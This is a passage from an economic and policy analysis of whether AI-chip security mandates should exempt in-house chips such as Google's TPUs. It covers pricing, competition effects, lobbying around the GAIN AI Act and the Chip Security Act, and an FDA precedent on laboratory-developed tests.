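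Nvidia could afford any of these burdens. It made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in that quarter. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing. That fall is about three times what a 1% burden would cause.

How much of the cost Nvidia would pass on is less clear. In the simplest textbook case, a monopolist whose sales fall at a constant rate as its price rises passes on half of any cost increase, but other patterns of demand give higher or lower figures. The chip shortage makes prediction harder. Customers are already queuing, so Nvidia could probably raise its prices without losing many sales. But it could already do that without a mandate, and whatever is stopping it would probably continue to do so.

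Nvidia can also treat its customers differently. In SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to buy them. They think Nvidia prefers investing in such customers to cutting its prices openly. If so, it would probably absorb the burden for companies that can leave and pass it on to those that can't. Even if Nvidia passed on half the burden on average, Microsoft could bear almost none of the burden on the chips it buys, while a small neocloud could bear nearly all of the burden on its own.

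### How many buyers would change chips

TPUs already cost much less than Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues compared the total cost of owning and running Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, with that of the GB200 and GB300, two Nvidia systems of the same period. For Google itself, an Ironwood chip cost about 44% less than a GB200. For an outside customer, whose price includes Google's profit, the saving was up to about 30% against the GB200 and 41% against the GB300. Ironwood's peak speed was about 10% lower, which offsets some of the saving.

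These figures come from one firm's cost model, which relies on an assumption about how much profit Google adds, and both companies have since released newer chips. Google claims an even larger advantage. In September 2026, Kurian said Google offered 2.7 times better price-performance for training, but IEEE ComSoc's account of the remark doesn't include what he was comparing it with.

An exemption would add little to a gap of this size. If computing on a GPU costs $100, the same work on a rented TPU costs about $70 by the 30% estimate. A 5% burden on chip prices would raise the GPU cost to $103, increasing the TPU's discount from 30% to 32%. A 1% burden would increase the discount to 30.4%, and a 15% burden to about 36%. A customer that has turned down a 30% discount probably won't switch for two more percentage points.

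The exemption would matter for work that costs about the same on either type of chip, counting the effort of adapting software, because a small price change can then determine which chip a company uses. Nobody has published data on how common such work is. As an illustration, suppose the cost differences are spread evenly over a range of 60 percentage points, from work that is 30% cheaper on GPUs to work that is 30% cheaper on captive chips. Making GPUs 0.6% more expensive would then move about 1% of all work to captive chips, a 3% increase would move 5%, and a 9% increase would move 15%.

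Those estimates are generous because they assume every buyer is free to choose and integrated clouds can get as many chips as they want.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can benefit when its competitors' costs go up. In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require such a loss, and it can work even if the rival stays in business. The rival cuts its output as soon as its costs rise, which lets the other company charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant company almost nothing.

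The same rule can also burden companies very differently without naming any of them. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small competitors, which relied heavily on labor, than for dominant companies, which relied more on machinery. A mandate on merchant chips would similarly raise costs more for neoclouds, which rely more on those chips than integrated clouds do.

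Their model has one dominant company and many small rivals, known as the competitive fringe. The dominant company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how customers and rivals respond:

Increase in price = increase in rivals' cost ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity × rivals' market share))

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the rivals expand their output when the price rises by 1%. If customers buy the same amount at any price, the demand elasticity is zero and the price rises by the full increase in the rivals' cost.

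In computing, an integrated cloud can be treated as the dominant company and neoclouds as the fringe. If neoclouds have half the rental market, the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 2, the rental price rises by half of the percentage increase in neoclouds' costs. A 5% burden on merchant chips, if fully passed on, would raise neoclouds' costs by 3% and the rental price by 1.5%.

Whether an integrated cloud gains depends on how much of its own computing runs on merchant chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's computing power, while every other hyperscaler relies mainly on Nvidia. A quarter of Google's computing would become 3% more expensive, so its average cost would rise by 0.75%. Google would gain because this is less than the 1.5% increase in price. A cloud with captive chips for a fifth of its computing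 would lose, because its average cost would rise by 2.4%. In this example, a cloud would break even if captive chips provided half of its computing.

So far, this section has compared the exemption with having no rule at all. Any integrated cloud would be better off with the exemption than under a rule that covers every chip, because it would avoid the rule's cost on at least some of its chips.

The exemption would do less to raise prices and shift customers during a GPU shortage than after it. When neoclouds can't get more GPUs and can rent out every one they have, their output hardly depends on the price. If the supply elasticity is 0.2 instead of 2, the rental price rises by only 0.27%, and even Google would be slightly worse off than with no rule. The neoclouds would keep renting out the same chips at nearly the same price but earn less.

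The theory fits the chip market itself less well, because the rival facing higher costs would be Nvidia, the dominant company. Salop and Scheffman also described a company that raises its rivals' costs on purpose. Here a government would raise those costs for security reasons, and their model leaves out the benefits of that security.

### What would slow the shift

Much of the mandate's cost would fall on hyperscalers because they buy so many merchant chips. According to secwatch.observer, they paid Nvidia $60.1 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, or 56% of its data-center revenue. They also rent GPUs from smaller companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. If a neocloud such as CoreWeave faced higher costs, it could pass part of the increase on to Microsoft.

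Moving software to a different chip takes time and specialists. Nvidia's CUDA software comes with many free programs that run efficiently from the start. Google has excellent tools for TPUs, but as of late 2025 it kept many of them to itself, and outsiders got weaker performance unless they invested in their own software. Patel and colleagues think Anthropic could make that investment because it had strong engineers, including former Google experts in compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip. Most companies would have to hire such people before switching saved them any money.

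Integrated clouds also can't expand at will, because TPUs compete with Nvidia's GPUs for factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory, and other designers may already have reserved the production capacity that extra TPUs would need. Nvidia has booked far ahead, and its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

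Chips also need data centers with enough power to run them. Patel and colleagues identified electric power as Google's main bottleneck, made worse by a contracting process that could take three years for a new data-center supplier. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, faces a similar limit. In September 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips, but he wondered whether customers could deploy them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

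These limits are not fixed. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that TPU shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The newer chips are more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled. This growth happened without any exemption and was much larger than the 1% or 5% in the example above. If a mandate had taken effect that quarter, it would have been very hard to tell how much of the growth it had caused.

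The Chip Security Act would have a smaller effect than a worldwide mandate because it doesn't cover chips in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China. Only about 18% has gone to all other countries, where most of the act's burden would fall. A customer that wanted to avoid a more expensive GPU in Malaysia could often rent one in Texas instead of switching to a TPU.

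### Who is most exposed

Neoclouds have the fewest ways to avoid the burden. Patel and colleagues argue that neoclouds Nvidia has invested in have a strong reason not to install other companies' chips. A neocloud that installed them might also worry about its place in the queue for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A small increase in cost can take a large share of a company's profit. Suppose a neocloud spends $90 for every $100 of revenue and can't raise its prices because Google hasn't raised its own.

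| Burden on merchant chips, fully passed on | Neocloud's cost per $100 of revenue | Profit | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90.00 | $10.00 | – |
| 1% | $90.54 | $9.46 | 5% |
| 5% | $92.70 | $7.30 | 27% |
| 15% | $98.10 | $1.90 | 81% |

Nvidia has a reason to limit this shift. Neoclouds don't design competing chips, so they are safer customers for Nvidia than Google or Amazon. The customer group that includes neoclouds, industrial companies and other business buyers spent $47.5 billion with Nvidia in the latest quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia could protect that business by giving neoclouds a discount that fully offsets the burden of the rules. But it would not have to, and neoclouds would depend on Nvidia even more.

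Chip startups would suffer in a different way. Salop and Scheffman note that higher average costs can persuade some companies not to enter a market. Their theory mostly concerns costs that grow with each unit sold. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends it to costs that a company pays regardless of how much it sells, which are more relevant to a startup. A uniform rule would also impose most of that fixed cost, but the exemption would put the startup at a further disadvantage when selling to an integrated cloud, because the cloud would compare the startup's chip with its own exempt one.

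The effect on AI developers would depend on what they can rent or build. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to GPUs, cost increases of 0.6%, 3% and 9% would have added about $60 million, $300 million and $900 million that quarter. Anthropic would pay much less because it uses TPUs and Trainium heavily, while a competitor that rented only GPUs would pay the full increase.

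The largest developers are also finding alternatives. Parekh (2026), in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve them. OpenAI has designed its own chip with Broadcom, and The Information has reported that Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture one. An exemption would give both companies another reason to develop their own chips, provided it also covered chips that a developer keeps in a data center run by someone else. A university laboratory or a small AI company could not do the same, since designing a chip makes sense only for a company that needs a great many.

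The exemption could also treat Google's customers differently depending on whether they buy TPUs or rent them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's 2025 agreement for a million TPUs was to buy 400,000, for about $10 billion, and rent 600,000 from Google. If the exemption covered only chips in their designer's own data centers, a 5% burden passed on in full would add about $500 million to the purchase and nothing to the rental. Oracle, which in October 2026 became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs, would have to charge for a feature that identical chips in Google's data centers wouldn't need.

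### Who designs and who owns the world's AI chips

The market for designing accelerators is already highly concentrated. The table shows shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* is the source of the figures. Peak speed is only a rough guide to a chip's usefulness.

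| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The figures leave out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's in-house chips, both of which were still few in number. Google's TPU shipments later reached about 2 million H100-equivalents in the three months to early August 2026, twice the figure in the table.

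Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. If three quarters of that was in TPUs, Google's TPUs made up nearly a fifth of the world's total.

The 71% figure overstates how much of the market would benefit from an exemption, because it includes Oracle, which doesn't design accelerators, and Meta, which has no cloud business through which to rent out its own. Cloud companies also don't use all the chips they own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in other companies' data centers. A cloud company can't easily take capacity away from a customer with a long contract, though it can set new terms when the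 contract ends.

The exemption could make chip design less concentrated but chip ownership more concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The shares in the table above give about 4,820. If five percentage points moved from Nvidia to Google, as in the earlier example of a 5% burden, the index for chip design would fall to about 4,430. But if Google kept those chips, and they replaced GPUs that many small neoclouds would have owned, Google's share of ownership would rise from 25% to 30%, and the index for ownership would rise by roughly 270 points. American merger guidelines treat an increase of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market as a warning sign.

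These two changes don't cancel out, because they affect different groups. Less concentration in design would help companies that buy chips, such as Microsoft, but more concentration in ownership would hurt those who rent computing power, such as a startup building an AI product.

### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have been concerned mainly with how hard it is for customers to switch cloud providers. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The deals required the AI developers to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services, and gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that competitors might not have. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for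 developers to switch clouds and could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained effective control of the company. It was more critical of the cloud market as a whole, concluding in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the obligations European law places on digital "gatekeepers".

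None of these inquiries covered governance features, but they suggest that an exemption's effects could outlast it. A developer that rewrote its software for TPUs to avoid a 3% cost increase would have little reason to switch back if the government later ended the exemption. Even a temporary exemption, lasting only while Google and Amazon prepared their chips for a mandate, could therefore move some customers to their clouds permanently.

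Google has by far the most in-house chips, but it is smaller than Amazon and Microsoft in ordinary cloud services, where the CMA put its British share at only 5–10%. An exemption that helped Google could weaken Amazon and Microsoft in that market while strengthening the largest owner of AI computing power.

### Captive chips as a check on Nvidia

There is a serious argument that an exemption would help competition. Nvidia sells about two-thirds of the world's new AI computing power and keeps three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit. AMD, its main merchant rival, shipped less than a quarter as much computing power as Google did in late 2025. The clearest limit on Nvidia's prices comes from its largest customers, who can build their own chips instead. OpenAI's 30% saving suggests how valuable that option can be, even to a company that has not yet switched. If an exemption led to more TPUs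 and Trainium chips, other buyers might get better terms from Nvidia as well.

The argument is stronger against a burdensome mandate than a light one. It also shows how a badly designed uniform rule could do harm. For example, if a rule required hardware that suited Nvidia's systems but forced Google to rebuild its custom networks, it would weaken Nvidia's strongest competitor.

TPUs don't seem to need the exemption to compete with Nvidia's chips. They were already much cheaper in 2025, and their shipments have since grown very quickly. A rule that added the same percentage to the cost of every chip would leave their price advantage intact. The exemption would also put AMD and the chip startups at a disadvantage, even though they are the only alternatives to Nvidia that would never compete with neoclouds for customers.

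The exemption could even weaken the competition that in-house chips create for Nvidia. TPUs put more pressure on Nvidia if Oracle, a bank or an AI developer can buy them outright than if Google only rents them to customers it chooses. Morgan Stanley's Nowak assumes that Google will earn a gross margin of 30% on the TPU systems it sells. If the rules imposed a burden of 5% of revenue on only the TPUs Google sold, and Google absorbed it, Google would lose a sixth of that profit. The same burden would take only a fifteenth of Nvidia's. Google would have a reason to sell fewer chips and rent out more, and Nvidia would face less competition for customers who want to own their hardware.

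## Who has lobbied, and who would lobby for or against parity?

In 2025 Amazon and Microsoft backed a bill that would have restricted Nvidia's sales but barely affected their own chips, so they might also back an exemption for captive chips. But most of their computing power comes from merchant chips, so they would gain more from light rules for every chip they control. Nvidia has the strongest reason to demand parity, which means regulating both merchant and captive chips or exempting both. Google's interests are changing fastest, because they become more like Nvidia's as it sells more TPUs.

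### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act was an attempt to put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones. It applied to companies seeking a license to sell advanced chips to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), the Senate version would have made these companies certify that American buyers had received public notice and a right of first refusal, meaning the option to buy the chips instead. The companies would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and no reason to expect the sale to cause one in the next 12 months.

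The bill also had a clause easing exports for trusted entities, and a hyperscaler shipping chips to its own foreign data centers would have been an obvious candidate for that status. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says supporters expected the law to give cloud companies preferential access to scarce chips for their data centers worldwide.

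According to the same report, Amazon joined Microsoft in supporting the bill, a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers. Anthropic also signaled support, while Google and Meta had not taken public positions.

Nvidia lobbied against the bill and denied that there was a problem to solve, saying "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." Nvidia had some independent support. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the bill protectionism, because it would have rationed even older chips that Chinese customers were otherwise free to buy. Brookings objected that foreign buyers would offer less for chips if an American company could take them at the last minute. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the bill, both donate to Brookings, so its opposition is a little more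 persuasive than it would otherwise be.

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was obviously short of chips at the time. Brookings quotes Amazon's Andy Jassy telling investors on October 30, 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, saying a day earlier that Microsoft had lacked space or power more than chips. The companies may have given their public support as insurance against a later shortage, which did arrive in 2026, or they may have cared more about easier exports to their own sites or slowing Chinese competitors.

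The Senate put the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but the House left it out, and the Trump administration was skeptical of it. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met separately with Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). That day he told reporters he was relieved by reports that lawmakers had dropped the measure, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. In a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren has since accused him of lobbying to kill it.

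CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million by the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. This is the best available spending figure, but it is not Nvidia's own lobbying budget, and not all of it concerned one bill.

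A rule could cost Nvidia far more than the campaign cost. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion. If a tracking rule cost it 0.1% of the revenue from a fifth of its sales, Nvidia would lose about $23 million a quarter, more than twice the cost of the campaign. So Nvidia would have good reason to lobby even against a cheap rule.

### What the GAIN fight says about an exemption

The GAIN AI Act would have worked much like a merchant-only rule, though it didn't mention captive chips. It would have required certifications from companies that wanted to sell chips to countries of concern. Amazon and Microsoft weren't selling their Trainium and Maia chips to anyone, so the main burden would have fallen on Nvidia and AMD.

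This shows that two hyperscalers were willing to publicly support restrictions on their most important supplier when they stood to benefit. It is weaker evidence that they would support a governance mandate on merchant chips alone. The GAIN AI Act offered them a better place in Nvidia's queue with no downside. A governance feature would not benefit them as buyers, and Nvidia might charge them for it.

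Google's silence is harder to interpret. Google relies mostly on TPUs, so a better place in Nvidia's queue was worth less to it than to Microsoft. It would also have shared in any priority that Microsoft and Amazon won, without quarreling with Nvidia. But a company can stay silent for many reasons, including disagreement among its executives, and Google's silence on this bill is weak evidence of how it would treat an exemption for TPUs.

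### The Chip Security Act

The public dispute over the Chip Security Act has mostly been between the chip industry and members of Congress. When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology for it already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association disputed this in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates potentially infeasible. Tom's Hardware noted that month that Nvidia also opposed mandatory tracking, even though it had developed its own tracking software.

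According to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia privately assured him that it could do what the bill required. If that is right, the company probably objected for a reason other than feasibility, such as the cost, the reaction of foreign customers or the prospect of stricter rules later.

The last of these worries looks reasonable. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster plans to introduce a tougher bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. A company that expects that bill to follow has a reason to oppose even a cheap location check.

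In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defense bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Mills names the AI OVERWATCH Act, another of the three export-control measures, so the report is better evidence of the companies' general approach than of their views on tracking.

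Nvidia's political position then got much worse. In early November, news broke of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates said this made new chip legislation more likely. Huang has since told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that by November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China.

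### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia supports efforts in Congress to give the Commerce Department's new remote access rule a basis in law, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. It endorsed the legislation on November 30, when it made its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for foreign neoclouds. Bloomberg's reporters called the announcement a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

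Nvidia also said it had always supported "first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That is close to the stated aim of the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia evidently objected to the bill because it would make this priority a legal duty.

Nvidia's endorsement of the remote access rule matters more for parity, because the rule covers rented in-house chips such as TPUs as well as rented GPUs. Nvidia may simply have wanted goodwill before its chief executive faced Congress, and the rule also limits foreign neoclouds that buy its GPUs. But Nvidia has much less to lose than Google from a rule on renting, because outsiders still usually rent TPUs rather than buy them.

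Jensen Huang took no position on the Chip Security Act in his prepared testimony on December 3. He wrote that the government sets policy, that Nvidia's job is to comply fully, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the hearing, he said he believed chips were being diverted after Nvidia sold them to computer makers, and that not every customer or country would accept Fleet Intelligence (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

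Both remarks could support a broader mandate. If smuggling happens further down the supply chain, Nvidia can argue that server makers and data-center operators should share the duty. If some customers refuse Nvidia's tool, Nvidia risks losing them to a company that doesn't require one, and a law that covered every designer would remove that risk. Huang did not make this argument himself, but Nvidia easily could.

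The bill's attestation option suits hyperscalers, but that is not evidence that they lobbied for it. The bill's supporters have their own reason to favor attestation, because it also works for air-gapped data centers.

### What each company would want

The rest of this section is prediction. The table ranks three outcomes by each party's commercial interest, assuming a feature that costs about 5% of a chip's price. If the feature were a cheap software check instead, the rankings would be similar, but only small companies would care much. "Merchant chips only" means the rule exempts chips in their designer's own data centers.

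| Party | Merchant chips only | All chips | No chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Worst | Second | Best |
| AMD | Worst | Second | Best |
| Chip startups | Worst | Almost as bad | Best |
| Google, if it sold few TPUs | Best | Worst | Second |
| Google, once it sells many TPUs | Second | Worst | Best |
| Amazon | Second | Worst | Best |
| Microsoft | Second | Worst | Best |
| Neoclouds | Worst | Second | Best |
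| AI developers that rent only GPUs | Worst | Second | Best |
| AI developers that rent mostly captive chips | Best or second | Worst | Best or second |
| Tracking vendors | Second | Best | Worst |

AMD ranks the options in the same order as Nvidia but is in a weaker position. It ships about a thirteenth as much computing power as Nvidia, so the fixed cost of a feature is probably higher per chip. It also lacks Nvidia's influence over neoclouds, which would help it impose a tracking tool on reluctant customers.

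Startups would care less about parity than one might expect, because most of their cost disadvantage comes from their small size and would remain under a uniform rule. A startup with a small lobbying budget would gain more by asking for shared servers or lighter requirements for small producers.

Amazon and Microsoft depend on Nvidia's GPUs but also compete with them through their own chips, Trainium and Maia. A burden on GPUs helps those chips but makes most of the two companies' computing more expensive. In the earlier pricing example, a cloud gained from a merchant-only rule, compared with no rule, only if it got more than half its computing from captive chips, and neither company is near that level.

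Amazon and Microsoft would benefit more from light treatment of any chip that a trusted operator controls, including the GPUs they buy. The trusted-entities clause in the GAIN AI Act was a step toward this, and so is attestation under the Chip Security Act. They will therefore probably lobby harder over what the Commerce Department accepts as an attestation than for a special rule for in-house chips.

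Neoclouds would side with Nvidia against an exemption and would probably leave most of the lobbying to it, because it supplies them and has invested in some of them. American neoclouds could also join Amazon and Microsoft in asking for easy attestation. Foreign neoclouds have less to gain from that, since Commerce would first have to find them reliable. They might prefer a rule on all chips to no rule if Commerce licensed more exports in return.

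AI developers would split according to which chips they use, and OpenAI might want an exemption that covered its own chip design. But developers' views on security could outweigh a cost difference of 1% or 2%.

Tracking vendors want the rule to cover as many chips as possible, including TPUs. But a broad mandate would do them little good if Commerce let chip designers track their own products, because Nvidia already gives its tracking software away. They would profit most by demanding an independent check, which would set them against both Nvidia and the hyperscalers.

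### When Google's interest would change

Google gains from a merchant-only rule as a cloud company and loses from it as a chip seller. The earlier pricing example gives a rough idea of how these effects compare. A 5% burden on merchant chips raised rental prices by 1.5% and Google's own computing costs by 0.75%, so Google gained 75 cents for every $100 of computing it rented out.

Sold TPUs would carry the same 5% burden. Suppose Google passes half of it on to buyers and absorbs the rest. The table shows how much rental revenue Google would then need for its gains to cover its losses, based on Morgan Stanley's forecast of TPU sales.

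| Period | TPU sales per year | Burden Google absorbs | Rental revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Almost none | Almost nothing | Almost none |
| Second half of 2026, at an annual rate | About $16 billion | $0.4 billion | $53 billion |
| 2027 | $84 billion | $2.1 billion | $280 billion |

Google Cloud's revenue is running at about $123 billion a year, including ordinary cloud services and TPU sales. Compared with no rule, a merchant-only rule could plausibly leave Google better or worse off in 2026. In 2027 Google would almost certainly be worse off, unless rentals grew enormously or TPU sales fell far short of the forecast.

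This calculation depends on invented elasticities and one analyst's forecast, but the direction of the result is fairly robust. If Google sells TPUs in large numbers, its first choice will be no mandate, the same as Nvidia's. It would still prefer an exemption for the TPUs it keeps to a rule that covers every chip. Nvidia could therefore count on Google to oppose a mandate, but not to support equal treatment once a mandate was certain. Amazon could face similar losses as a seller after Trainium sales begin in late 2027.

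### Parity upward or downward

Nvidia could seek parity by asking Congress either to exempt its chips from the rule or to extend the rule to TPUs. Either change would remove the competitive distortion, but only the exemption would save Nvidia money on each chip.

On a $30,000 GPU with a 5% burden, downward parity would save up to $1,500. Upward parity would save nothing and would only stop the TPU's price advantage from growing from about 30% to 32% in the earlier example. Nvidia therefore has an incentive to lobby for downward parity as long as it thinks it can win, and for upward parity only once some mandate looks certain. Its actions in the autumn of 2026 roughly follow this order. It reportedly lobbied to weaken the defense bill in September, and it supported the remote access rule by the end of November. However, the scandal around Huang explains the timing equally well.

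Nvidia also has to be careful about lobbying to extend the rules to in-house chips, because hyperscalers provide more than half of its data-center revenue and wouldn't welcome a campaign to regulate their own chips. Nvidia might prefer to let security-minded lawmakers argue for it. Warren's call to tag every exported chip would already cover TPUs.

### Two theories of regulatory politics

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Among other things, they want the government to hinder substitutes for their product and support complements, the goods that customers use with it. In Stigler's example, butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

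In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how such rules win support. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

The coalition behind the GAIN AI Act fits Yandle's account well. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, could argue for the bill on national security grounds, while Amazon and Microsoft stood to get chips sooner. A similar coalition could form behind an exemption for captive chips, with the companies' custody of the chips as the public-interest argument. That case would be harder to make, though, because people who worry about smuggling or dangerous AI have little reason to want fewer chips covered.

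But the GAIN coalition lost, even though it had a public-spirited case and two of the world's richest companies on its side. Stigler's theory can explain this, since Nvidia had much more to lose than any one cloud company had to gain. The theory has more trouble explaining why, in 2026, the Chip Security Act is close to passing over the objections of the industry it regulates. It fits best when few voters are paying attention, and the bill follows a scandal that made export controls front-page news.

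It may fit the next stage better, because the bill leaves many of its details to Commerce and few voters follow such decisions. CBS News reports, citing unnamed sources, that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have just as much reason to make their case to Commerce.

Public comments should soon provide better evidence than these predictions. Commerce is already taking comments on the remote access rule. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, Commerce will also have to ask the public which companies the main requirement should cover. A hyperscaler that wanted special treatment for its own chips would probably have to ask for it then.

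## What happened when other industries exempted in-house production?

Exemptions for in-house production have been hard to confine and hard to end. In Indian electricity and American trucking, companies rearranged ownership and contracts so that work for others would count as in-house, and courts spent decades deciding which arrangements qualified. In American medical testing, laboratories sued and defeated their regulator's attempt to end their exemption. These three cases are better evidence about the law and politics of exempting in-house chips than about the effect on market shares, because there are few good measurements of that effect.

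### Tests that a laboratory designs for itself

A clinic that wants a blood sample tested can buy a kit from a manufacturer or send the sample to a laboratory that has designed its own test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews kits as medical devices. The laboratory's version, called a laboratory developed test, competes with the kits, but the laboratory sells only the result, much as Google rents out time on a TPU without selling the chip.

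The FDA maintained that it had authority over these tests too, but it used "enforcement discretion", meaning it chose not to apply its rules to them. It usually explained that early tests of this kind were simple and served small numbers of local patients. A separate federal law sets standards for how the laboratories operate, so they were never free of oversight. McDonald Hopkins' *Final FDA rule regulating laboratory developed tests* notes that the FDA had been signaling for about two decades that it intended to regulate the tests themselves.

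The agency finally proposed a rule in October 2023 and issued it on May 6, 2024. The rule would have phased out the exemption over four years, according to *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (Gonzalez, 2025). Gonzalez's law firm represented some of the plaintiffs who challenged the rule. *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, a statement by the laboratories' trade association, ACLA, says the rule would have covered virtually all laboratory-developed tests.

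Kit makers' position in the market suggests that they had a commercial reason to want the rule, since it would have put their competitors through a similar process. The laboratories sued to stop it. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA) and one of its members brought one case. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, brought another in August 2024 and called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", as Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule* reports. Both argued that the FDA had exceeded its legal authority and acted arbitrarily.

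On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal district court in Texas threw out the whole rule, less than 11 months after the FDA had issued it. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) explains that he relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. He interpreted the law himself and concluded that the FDA "lacks the authority to regulate laboratory-developed test services", which implies that it had no power to grant or withdraw the exemption.

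### India's captive power plants

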